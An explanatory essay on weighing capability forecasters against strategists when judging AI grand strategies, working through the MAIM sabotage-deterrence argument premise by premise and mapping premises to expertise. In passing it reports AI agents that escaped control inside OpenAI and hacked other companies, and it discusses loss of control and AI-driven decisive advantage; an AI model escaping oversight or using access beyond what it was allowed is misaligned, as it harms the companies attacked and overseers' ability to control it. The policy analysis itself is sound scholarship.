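# Dividing authority between capability forecasters and strategists in judging AI grand strategy

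## What AI grand-strategy proposals claim, and the two kinds of experts who judge them

A grand strategy is a state's overall plan for using its military, economic and diplomatic means to secure its long-term aims. *AI and Grand Strategy*, a paper by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), defines it as "a state's theory for how to best secure itself". Since about 2024, AI researchers, company heads and security analysts have drawn up grand strategies for a world in which machines become far more capable than people. Some want their country to build such machines first, and others want nobody to build them. All of these proposals combine claims about what AI systems will be able to do, and how soon, with claims about how governments, rivals and allies will respond, and few people are expert in both subjects.

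### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them at nearly all such tasks. Writers disagree about how capable AI must be to count as AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires AGI to equal the most competent humans, and mentions that a few authors believe it already exists. A predicted date for AGI therefore means little without a definition. In US government documents, "Super Intelligence" can now mean AI of any kind, because President Trump ordered the federal government on 29 September 2026 to write it in place of "AI" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

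Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The case for a fast takeoff starts with AI that does AI research. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) ask the reader to imagine one system that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, and then 10,000 copies of it designing the next generation. If the copies together sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. According to Rendall and colleagues, sceptics commonly reply that even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production. That objection applies more to how fast AI would change economies and armies than to how fast the AI itself would improve.

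A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that no rival or coalition could resist the state that holds it. Hendrycks and colleagues call much the same thing a "strategic monopoly". They distinguish it from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could subdue its adversaries in most respects but their nuclear weapons would still protect them from the worst outcomes. To move from subnuclear dominance to a strategic monopoly, a state would need a way to counter those weapons, such as a means of finding hidden submarines and mobile launchers or a missile defence that stops every missile. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could thwart such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

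Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from an act by threatening a response that would harm it more than the act would benefit it. It works only if the adversary believes that the other side can and would carry out the threat. Escalation is the movement of a conflict to a wider or more violent level, and strategists often picture the levels as rungs on a ladder. Hendrycks and colleagues draw a ladder for attacks on AI projects that rises from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres to general hostility between the states.

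### Four families of proposal

The oldest of the current families of proposals is the race to lead. In an early statement of it, the essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible, that superintelligence could soon follow, and that the United States and its allies had to reach it first because of the military power it would bring. Later that year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In 2026 the most powerful adherent is the Trump administration. Trump said in September that he worried about ceding America's edge to China and that winning would help to address AI's risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence,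 which six large AI and chip companies signed later that month, calls for outside evaluators and board oversight but, in Basu's account, leaves the companies to police themselves. Because the commission wanted a state project and the administration relies on private firms, Hendrycks and colleagues treat the two as separate strategies and criticise each on its own grounds.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter one another from bidding for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any such bid. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They reason that a rival's bid endangers a state whether it succeeds or fails, since success puts the rival in command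 and failure may release an AI that nobody controls. They think this mutual deterrence already exists by default, because they assume that a rival's AI project is relatively easy to spy on and damage. They also propose keeping advanced chips and dangerous models from terrorists, and strengthening the state's own economy and armed forces. Mazarr, who critiques MAIM in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, notes that Hendrycks remains its chief advocate and has published a reply to critics with Adam Khoja.

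Proposals to restrain or pace development range from a ban to a modest slowing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and they want states to agree not to build it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) points to AI agents that got loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. The usual objection to a moratorium is that each state gains by breaking it, and Hendrycks and colleagues add that nobody could verify compliance. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) answers the first objection with a model in which a mutual moratorium can serve a state's own interest, and serves it better the more harm the state expects from losing control.

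Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, takes a moderate position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes three steps: giving outside evaluators employee-like access to each leading company, having companies in democracies agree to limit the pace of progress with their governments' help, and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian states. He hopes to gain perhaps a year or two for safety work. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep export controls on China. His version of pacing therefore keeps much of the race to lead. Lonergan and Jensen use "restraint" differently in the title of their CSIS paper, to mean a smaller American military role abroad, which they combine with lighter regulation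 of AI at home.

The last family of proposals aims to make a country and its AI industry hard to cripple, so that the country can fall behind a rival for a time, or suffer an AI-enabled attack, without disaster. Most of the leading versions come from RAND, an American research organisation with a long history in nuclear strategy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) say explicitly that their strategy is not a plan to win the race or to slow it. Michael Mazarr, also writing for RAND, combines resilience with mutual promises not to attack the other side's AI programmes. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) treats the competition as a long one in which harm from accidents and misuse counts against the gains, so a country able to absorb shocks has an edge.

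### Forecasters and strategists

Capability forecasters are experts in what AI systems will be able to do and when. They include machine-learning researchers, evaluators who test new models, and people who specialize in forecasting. Much of their evidence is numerical. They run models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and extend the trends in the results. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between the computing power that went into a model and its benchmark performance. Such a trend supports a forecast only if the relation continues to hold and the benchmark measures something that matters. Rendall and colleagues complain that present assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often off target.

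Forecasters also survey one another. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, the combined estimate was a 50% chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. On takeoff, more than half saw at least an even chance that technology would advance more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Expected dates have since become much earlier, and many researchers now expect AGI within a decade. Such surveys collect the informed opinions of people who work with the systems, but these opinions are not measurements.

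Strategists are experts in how states behave in competition and conflict: scholars of international relations, security analysts and experienced officials. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) offers a fair sample of them. RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the volume from experts in AI, international relations and national security, including Fearon. Fearon is best known for his theory of why states sometimes fight even when a bargain would leave both better off. One reason is that each state has private knowledge of its own strength and a motive to misstate it. Rendall and colleagues apply this idea to AI, which can't be counted the way planes or missiles can, so two governments could look at the same AI programmes and each conclude that it would win.

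Strategists cannot rerun a crisis, so they rely on history. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and take this as a sign that fear of a rising rival tempts states to strike first. But the United States did not strike, and a strategist could cite the same episode for caution. A single case seldom decides a question, and much of a strategist's skill is knowing which cases resemble the present one.

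Formal models are another source. In a RAND model of the AGI race, states decide whether to speed up by weighing the gain from being first against dangers such as uncontrolled AI, misuse and war. The results suggest that incentives will continue to favour acceleration. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses its own model and finds that a moratorium is possible. Both models need estimates of the winner's advantage and the danger of losing control, which game theory does not provide.

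The two groups overlap slightly. Miles Brundage, a contributor to the RAND and Perry World House volume, worked for years at OpenAI, and Hendrycks is a machine-learning researcher who writes about deterrence. Expertise depends more on the question than on the person, so someone with authority on training runs may have little on Chinese crisis behaviour.

### Why a reader must defer, and why one group is not enough

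Hardly any reader can check these claims themselves. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) that this is the normal condition of knowledge. A layperson can have good reason to think that an expert has good reasons for a belief, even if the layperson does not have those reasons and might not understand them. If it were irrational to believe the expert on that basis, most of what anyone believes about medicine or physics would be irrational, and so would much of what physicists believe about their own experiments. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, who had to rely on one another for parts of the work they could not have done or checked themselves. He concluded that believing something on an expert's word can be rational, and that a layperson who insists on working everything out alone will often end up with worse-founded beliefs.

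The argument justifies trusting an expert only on matters that the reader has reason to think the expert has inquired into. A forecaster's years of working with AI models are a reason to listen to them on takeoff speed, but not on whether Beijing would bomb a data centre.

If the commission's proposed Manhattan Project is meant to gain a decisive strategic advantage, it depends on at least two premises. The timeline premise is that a crash programme would reach superintelligence within a few years and well before any rival. The escalation premise is that China would not wreck the project or start a war over it in the meantime. Hendrycks and colleagues deny the second, arguing that satellites could easily observe the site, an attack could disable it, and China would not sit idle. Mazarr cites reports that Chinese experts see no moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching and regard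 the competition as gradual. But those reports describe a time when the US had declared no crash programme, so they leave open how Beijing would react to one, and benchmarks can't settle that question.

Suppose the reader now defers to a forecaster on the whole plan. The forecaster gives the timeline premise 80%, on good evidence, and guesses 80% for the escalation premise. If the two are independent, the chance that both hold is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The reader sees only that figure, from a respected expert, and can't tell that it rests partly on an amateur's guess. A reader could make the same mistake with Amodei's pacing plan. Amodei runs an AI company, so he has a close view of how fast models improve, along with a commercial stake in the answer, but the plan's third step depends on what an authoritarian government would agree to and whether anyone could verify it.

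Deferring to strategists on everything means relying on amateur guesses about technology. Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, for example, rests on the technological forecast that superintelligence will come in "a thousand incremental steps", unevenly across fields, so that no single moment offers anyone absolute dominance. Amodei reports that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. Faster progress could still be uneven, so his report does not refute Mazarr's forecast, but it is relevant to that forecast in a way that Mazarr's knowledge of great-power rivalry is not.

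RAND has seen this dependence in its own exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of them in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an "AGI". Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they thought the technology was. Those who believed AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

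## Breaking a proposal into premises

The participants in RAND's exercises disagreed about policy because they disagreed about the technology, but their advice alone would not have shown this. To find such disagreements, a reader can rewrite a proposal as a short list of premises that together imply its conclusion, then ask how likely each one is. MAIM, the plan to deter a bid for superintelligence by threatening sabotage, is a convenient first example because several critics have already criticized it in detail and its chief advocate has answered them.

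### The argument for MAIM

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the claims that a bid for superintelligence endangers rival states whether it succeeds or fails, and that those states can stop it. Rivals therefore have more to fear from waiting than from acting. A state tempted to race must assume that others will wreck its project before it is finished, so it holds back.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give specifics for the claim about means. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years.

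They also explain how MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state practising MAIM strikes first to stop a project it fears. That state needs no arsenal that can survive a first strike, and its threat works even if the victim can't tell who carried out the sabotage. This answers part of an earlier critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Wildeford and Delaney listed seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable and found MAIM weak on all of them, including attribution and the ability to retaliate. Mazarr accepts that MAIM is a doctrine of striking first, but considers that a flaw. He thinks the Cold War never became a direct war because neither side could gain from a first strike.

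### Three premises and their product

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025), Oscar Delaney later reduced the argument to three premises and gave each a credence, or degree of belief. For simplicity, Delaney assumes that the United States leads and China sabotages it, though the roles could be reversed and Russia could take China's place.

| Premise | Credence | What the credence assumes | Chance that all premises so far hold |
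|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation: China expects near-total disempowerment if the US alone develops superintelligence | 70% | No other premise | 70% |
| Sabotage: China attacks US AI development and delays it by at least six months | 60% | Expectation | 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% |
| Concession: the US backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | Expectation and sabotage | 0.42 × 0.6 ≈ 25% |

By near-total disempowerment Delaney means that the Communist Party has lost power or that China is no longer a great power.

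Out of 100 hypothetical futures, China expects disempowerment in 70. In 42 of those 70 it also carries out sabotage that works, and in about 25 of those 42 the US gives way. The other 75 futures fall into three groups. In 30, China never expects disempowerment. In 28, it does, but it either does not attack or achieves too little by attacking. In the last 17, its sabotage works but the US presses on. MAIM's critics fear those 17 futures most, and someone who heard only the 25% figure would not know about them.

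The 60% credence in sabotage is thus conditional on China already expecting to be disempowered. Someone who lowered it because China may never expect this would count the same doubt twice.

Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. But the sabotage premise already includes a six-month delay, so given these credences, the chance of such a slowdown is at least 42%. The 25% fits Delaney's other, stronger conclusion that the US will not develop superintelligence unilaterally. The mismatch is easy to spot because Delaney defined the premises precisely.

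### What will happen and what states should do

That stronger conclusion is descriptive, a prediction about what states will do. Delaney also draws a normative conclusion, that the safest likely path is for the US and China to raise their AI capabilities slowly and together, each under continued threat of sabotage, and that people who want a good outcome should try to bring this about.

Wildeford and Delaney complained that the 2025 paper blurred description and recommendation. A reader who defended the paper in the comments under their article conceded that it could have been clearer. The reader took MAIM to be a description of a situation in which states can cripple one another's AI projects today and have reason to, and a recommendation that they keep things that way as technology changes, for example by not moving data centres underground.

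A person can accept either conclusion and reject the other, thinking MAIM unlikely but worth working for, or likely and disastrous. These views favour different policies. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should want American data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and should forgo the highest grade of cybersecurity. People who would rather the US raced should want hardened data centres and a promise of severe retaliation.

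The recommendation depends on two value premises that the prediction does not need: how bad a nuclear war would be, especially for the long-term future, and how good a future shared with China would be compared with one that the US dominates. It also needs the further factual premises that a slowdown would improve the odds of solving alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and that no better plan is feasible.

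The choice between MAIM and a US race can depend on value premises, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a joint slowdown under MAIM raises the chance of solving alignment from 40% to 60%, a US race carries no risk of war, and a future with either unsolved alignment or nuclear war is worth nothing. If a shared future is as good as an American one, MAIM is the better choice as long as its risk of nuclear war is below one in three. If a shared future is worth only three-quarters as much, the limit falls to one in nine. Below two-thirds, MAIM is worse even with no risk of war. Evidence about AI or Beijing cannot settle which of these valuations to adopt.

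One of the best-known exchanges over MAIM is partly of this kind. Soon after the proposal appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence. Whoever is right about the ethics, the 25% does not change unless leaders' sense of legitimacy affects what they dare to do.

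### Objections to each premise

Some critics dismiss the proposal as a whole. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, presents it as an example of technologists' hype about military AI's effect on deterrence. "Hype" could mean that the technology will fall short of expectations or that states will not react to it as predicted. These are different mistakes, and readers can weigh an objection more easily once they know which premise it would make less likely.

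Wildeford and Delaney dispute the expectation premise, arguing that no country may get far enough ahead. They put China only about six months behind the US and think it could probably steal a leading model if it could not match one. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a short lead could become overwhelming during an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research on their successors. Dominance could come about this way, but how likely it is depends on how fast the recursion would run, about which Mazarr is far more sceptical, and on whether even a superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence.

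The premise is also about what Beijing expects, and Beijing could be wrong. Wildeford and Delaney's first version began with the claim that superintelligence leads to world domination. Delaney's later version replaces this with a claim about Chinese beliefs, which fits the argument better because a state acts on the danger it perceives. According to Delaney, a larger share of influential people in China than in the US appear to doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rival technology and prepare to disrupt it, and that Chinese analysts are presumably as alert as American ones. Such routine preparation is a good reason to think that China will have plans for sabotage, but a weaker reason to think that its leaders will come to expect their own downfall. In comparing Chinese analysts with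 American ones, they also assume away the difference that Delaney reports. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in *AI Frontiers*, an online magazine that Hendrycks edits, objects that states may be unable to observe one another's progress well enough.

The RAND critics mainly dispute the sabotage premise. As Mazarr restates their case, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier projects are easy to cripple. The two sides seem to be counting different things. Hundreds of targets may be a fair count of all the sites that support AI in a large country, while a single frontier project may depend on a handful of them. The critics' figure matters more if a damaged project can quickly move its work elsewhere.

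*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, raises a related doubt, arguing that sabotage delays a project without denying it success. According to the essay, developers whose training run has been corrupted can return to the last good copy of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games the essay's author has seen, a limited sample, covert sabotage slowed both countries' AI but stopped neither. This argument does little to weaken the premise as Delaney words it, since a six-month delay is enough to make it true. It weakens the concession premise more, because a government that expects only a delay has less reason to give up.

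China might also be able to hurt the US programme but not dare to. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the US declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. The RAND critics add that neither side would know when the other had become dangerous, so each would watch for signs with near paranoia, in what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race itself, and that MAIM would reduce it by adding agreed ladders of escalation, talks and verification. This reply gives some support to the recommendation, at least if the alternative is a race without rules, but less if the alternative is Mazarr's, in which both sides promise not to attack. It does not defend the prediction, because fear of escalation would restrain China whatever the source of the danger.

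The dispute over red lines, the thresholds that would trigger an attack, also concerns the sabotage premise. Wildeford and Delaney worry that the US could advance by "salami slicing", in steps so small that none would justify an attack. Three of the seven conditions for deterrence in MIRI's essay concern the line. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing it, and other states must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly. Hendrycks has proposed intelligence recursion as the line. The MIRI essay objects that this is as late as anyone could react, and that the systems that write software for ordinary purposes could also do the forbidden research. It recommends earlier lines that are easier to watch, such as limits on making advanced chips or on gathering them in data centres.

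Hendrycks and Khoja answer first that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond, and second that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have never said exactly how bad a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. But unlike a nationwide blackout, a gradual handover of research to AI is not an obvious event. The example also counts against MAIM, because if a vague American threat does deter large cyberattacks, it may also deter a Chinese cyberattack on American AI, one of the cheaper forms of sabotage that MAIM relies on.

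On the concession premise, Rehman and colleagues argue that a state has little reason to halt its programme under threat of sabotage, since it loses the programme either way. The argument can be written algebraically. Let V be the value of winning the race, p the chance that sabotage stops the programme, and C whatever harm an attack does beyond that. If halting is worth nothing, racing is worth (1 − p)V − pC. When C is zero, this is positive for any p below 100%, so the threat deters nobody. At a p of 90%, C must be more than a ninth of V before halting is better. If V is mastery of the world, only wider attacks could do that much harm. MIRI's essay reaches the same conclusion without the algebra. It adds that widening the attacks would shift deterrence from making an act fail, which is fairly stable, to punishing it, which is more dangerous.

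The algebra leaves out some considerations that favour MAIM. The MIRI essay concedes that a cautious government might hold back if it were nearly certain to lose a huge investment. Delaney argues that if China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI. Halting would then bring the US a joint slowdown, which is worth more than nothing. Delaney adds that most Americans care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, although hawks could still prevail by portraying restraint as weakness.

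In reply to the RAND argument, Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even against a state that refused to stop. Gradually harsher sabotage could push the state towards safer methods, make it spend money on protection, and expose its intentions. These are reasons to adopt MAIM even if the concession premise is false. The prediction depends instead on their second claim, that no state would in practice persist against such a response regardless of the consequences.

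### Too many premises

Splitting an argument up can mislead the person who does it. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and multiplied them to get an overall chance of about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky discussed the forecast in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put the chance at 74%.

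Yudkowsky blames three habits for results like this. People estimate the probability of each stage from what they know now, when they should imagine that every earlier stage has already happened and consider what they would have learned from it. Someone who had watched Trump get through four stages would give him better odds in the fifth. People also overlook other routes to the same outcome. And they are reluctant to assign high probabilities, so multiplying enough stages together will make any outcome look unlikely.

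Delaney's estimate shows how strong this last effect can be. If we split each of the three premises into three smaller ones, and a cautious reader gives each of the nine 80%, the product is 13%. That is about half of Delaney's 25%, though nobody has learned anything new about China or AI. To get back to 25%, the reader would have to give each premise about 86%. Few people can tell 80% from 86% by introspection, but the difference is enough to halve the result.

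Jeff Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), after Yudkowsky ridiculed his estimate of the odds that a frozen body could one day be revived. He agreed that people misuse the method but pointed out that his own probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps. He admitted that his first version had so many categories for "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure. Businesses, he noted, routinely estimate how many customers will complete a purchase by multiplying the rates for each step, and do better that way than by guessing the total. But businesses can check those rates against thousands of past customers, and nobody has a record of past superintelligence races. A single surprising election doesn't refute the method, and Yudkowsky himself allowed that a low initial estimate for Trump might have been reasonable.

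Delaney uses only three premises, each conditional on those before it, and so mostly avoids the problem with long lists. A bigger problem is that the conclusion could be true even if one of the premises is false. The sabotage premise requires an actual attack, but deterrence works best when no attack is needed. Delaney notes that if Washington thought an attack very likely, it might decide not to race, or at least not visibly. There would then be no sabotage, and the premise would be false even though MAIM had worked. Russia might also act even if China did not. The 25% is therefore better read as the chance of one route to the descriptive conclusion than of the conclusion itself.

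### Hidden premises

A list of premises can also be too short. The sabotage premise joins three claims: that China would decide to attack, that it could reach the right targets, and that the damage would delay the US by at least six months. Someone who knows Chinese politics might assign the whole premise 60% after considering only the first claim. The estimate would then seem to be about willingness to attack, which would obscure the RAND critics' objection about means.

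The conclusion may also depend on other premises missing from the list. A reader can find them by trying to describe a future in which every listed premise is true but the conclusion is false. For example, China might expect the worst and attack, and the US might publicly back down but finish a superintelligence in a hidden facility two years later. All three of Delaney's premises would then be true, but the US would still have developed superintelligence unilaterally. So the argument needs a fourth premise, that the pause lasts. Wildeford and Delaney's earlier version included such a step, a stable equilibrium without war or an all-out race. The later version leaves it out of the multiplication, although Delaney says afterwards that stability is a further question and depends crucially on verification. Giving the missing premise a probability of 50% would lower the answer from 25% to about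 13%.

That is the same figure as in the nine-part version, but now the reader has a reason for it. Adding a premise that the conclusion needs corrects a mistake, whereas splitting one that people already judge well only gives them more chances to be too cautious. Delaney flags another simplification, which is that the US acts as a single decision-maker, even though private companies make many of the choices about AI. If a company could carry on after Washington backed down, the concession premise would not be enough either.

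### A race-to-lead plan in the same form

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the view that a country should race: AGI is feasible soon; a state that controls AGI while its competitors do not will have a decisive strategic advantage; the country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage; and someone else is racing or probably will. They distinguish the claim that racing serves the country's own interest from the claim that it is morally right, which also requires the premise that this country's victory would be much better for the world.

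Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then accept all four assumptions for the sake of argument and still reject the race, because racing would itself make catastrophe more likely. The case for racing therefore needs a fifth assumption, that the advantage of leading outweighs the dangers that racing adds. Supporters of the race tend to picture a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In the version that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum construct for them, a state that races alone gets 4, and the state it leaves behind gets 0. Both get 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. These payoffs depend on the fifth assumption, since a large enough risk of losing control of the AI would reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to less than 3. They also object that the game treats the rival's choice as fixed, when one country's racing can provoke another to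 race.

A race achieves what its supporters hope only if AGI really brings a decisive advantage, whereas MAIM requires only that China expects it to. If China is wrong, its sabotage could stop an American programme that would never have brought dominance.

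## Deciding which expertise each premise needs

Once a proposal is broken into premises, a reader has to decide whom to believe about each one. The wording of a premise is a poor guide to which expertise it needs. For example, satellite images and records of electricity use would do more to settle the premise "China could not hide a large training run" than any knowledge of Chinese foreign policy would, even though the premise seems to be about China.

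### A test for assigning premises

To decide which expertise a premise needs, it helps to ask what evidence would change a well-informed person's mind about it, who works with that evidence, and whether those people find out when they are wrong. The first two answers identify the right experts, and the third affects how much confidence their judgment deserves.

Delaney's sabotage premise combined three claims, and each needs different experts. Learning how Party leaders talk about American AI in private might change an informed person's mind about whether China would decide to attack, and China specialists and intelligence analysts look for such evidence. Whether saboteurs could reach the right machines depends on how well those machines withstand break-ins, which security engineers and military hackers know most about. Whether the damage would last six months depends on how fast engineers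 can restore a training run and replace chips, and people who run data centres have done both. Deterrence theorists and people who extend benchmark trends aren't the best people to ask about any of these claims.

If no evidence would change an informed mind, the premise is probably a value judgement or too vague to assign.

The test also shows where an argument goes beyond one group's knowledge. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the world would have a century's worth of new science, and the missile submarines that the US is now building might no longer be able to hide. A machine-learning researcher can help judge whether AI could speed up research that much. What researchers would discover depends partly on how sound and other signals travel through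 seawater, and sonar engineers know more about that.

The reason for asking about feedback comes from psychology. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in expert judgement, while Gary Klein had studied how well firefighters and nurses judge under pressure. In "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (2009) they agreed that people develop skilled intuition only when their surroundings are regular enough to learn from and they have long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A fire commander soon learns whether a floor held, but a deterrence theorist may never learn whether a threat prevented a war or the other side had no plan to start one. A reader still has to check people's records to see whether those who get better feedback have also been more accurate about AI or about crises.

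The table applies the test to twelve premises that AI grand strategies commonly use.

| Kind | Premise | Evidence that would change an informed mind | Who works with it | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI will do nearly all AI research within a few years (automation of research) | How AI agents perform on unpublished research problems, and how much they speed up real projects | Machine-learning researchers, evaluators | Within weeks, but only on parts of the job |
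| Capability | Progress will then become ten times faster (takeoff speed) | How far progress depends on ideas and how far on computing power for experiments | Machine-learning researchers, economists of innovation | None yet on the event itself |
| Capability | A few sites will hold most of the computing power for frontier AI | Chip sales, power contracts, satellite images, attempts to train one model across distant sites | Chip-industry analysts, data-centre engineers | Every few months |
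| Strategic | A state that falls behind will see its rival's AI project as a mortal danger (threat perception) | Records of how governments judged rivals' weapons programmes, current intelligence | Diplomatic historians, scholars of foreign policy, intelligence analysts | Often decades late, when archives open |
| Strategic | The US would risk nuclear war to finish its project (resolve) | Conduct in past crises, what leaders have staked in public, war games | Deterrence theorists, former officials | Rare, because few crises go so far |
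| Strategic | Both sides would keep a promise to slow down (credible commitment) | Compliance with arms-control treaties, what inspectors can detect | Arms-control scholars, negotiators, inspectors | Over years, and from treaties on other technologies |
| Strategic | The Netherlands and Japan would keep restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to China (alliance cohesion) | Licensing decisions, lobbying by exporters, elections | Specialists on those countries, diplomats | Fairly regular |
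| Strategic | Armed forces would quickly turn better AI into military advantage | Exercises, procurement records, performance in war | Officers, procurement officials, historians of military innovation | After exercises and wars |
| Neither | Other senior figures could restrain a Chinese leader who wanted to attack (elite politics) | Appointments, purges, Party documents | Specialists in Communist Party politics | Partial, when the Party announces promotions and dismissals |
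| Neither | Hackers could damage a training run for weeks before anyone noticed (cyber operations) | Authorised test attacks, investigations of real ones | Security engineers, military hackers | Fast, but often secret |
| Neither | The leader in AI would grow rich enough to outspend its rivals (economics) | Productivity, investment, how fast firms adopt AI | Economists | Every quarter, though statisticians revise the figures |
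| Neither | Rival companies would follow one that slowed down | Rivals' training and release dates, their hiring, their internal debates | Economists who study competition between firms, company insiders | Within months, though motives stay hidden |

The premises on threat perception and elite politics are easy to confuse, but they need different expertise. A scholar may know a lot about how governments react to rising rivals without knowing who in Beijing could overrule whom. The premise on elite politics needs someone who reads Party documents in Chinese and has followed the careers of the people involved. Some other premises, including military adoption, only partly fit their place in the table, because whether they hold also depends on what the AI can do.

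People who publish lists of open questions can also assign them to the wrong experts. Pruet and colleagues hope AI companies can help reduce technical uncertainties, among which they include whether computing capability will become a decisive resource for national power. The companies know what computing power costs and how much it improves model performance, but it would take economists and historians to judge whether a country with more of it would outcompete one with more factories or more oil.

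### Contributory and interactional expertise

The phrase "works with the evidence" could cover both the engineer who runs experiments and the analyst who reads about them. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans separate the two in "The Third Wave of Science Studies" (2002) and in their book *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work and add to it. Interactional expertise is the ability to talk fluently about that work with the people who do it, usually gained by spending years around them.

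Collins spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves, without doing their physics. In a 2006 test, Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same seven questions, and nine other researchers in the field tried to identify the physicist. Seven could not decide, and two chose Collins.

Several people who write on AI grand strategy have interactional expertise in a field where they have never worked. A security analyst who has talked with AI researchers for years can tell a mainstream claim from a fringe one and notice when a strategy paper relies on an outdated one. Such people are well placed to assign premises to experts and question the experts on them. Collins's result is weaker evidence that they would estimate probabilities well, because his test measured whether someone sounded like the field, and nobody in any field knows how fast AI would improve after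 automating its own research. Someone who talks exactly like a machine-learning researcher will probably repeat the researchers' opinion on that question, including any errors, so a reader who counts it as an independent second opinion would be giving the researchers' view too much weight.

Collins and Evans also argue that people can have contributory expertise without a certificate. One of their examples, from research by Brian Wynne, is about sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, after fallout from Chernobyl reached their hills in 1986. The farmers knew the land and how their sheep grazed, but government scientists took little account of this knowledge when advising them.

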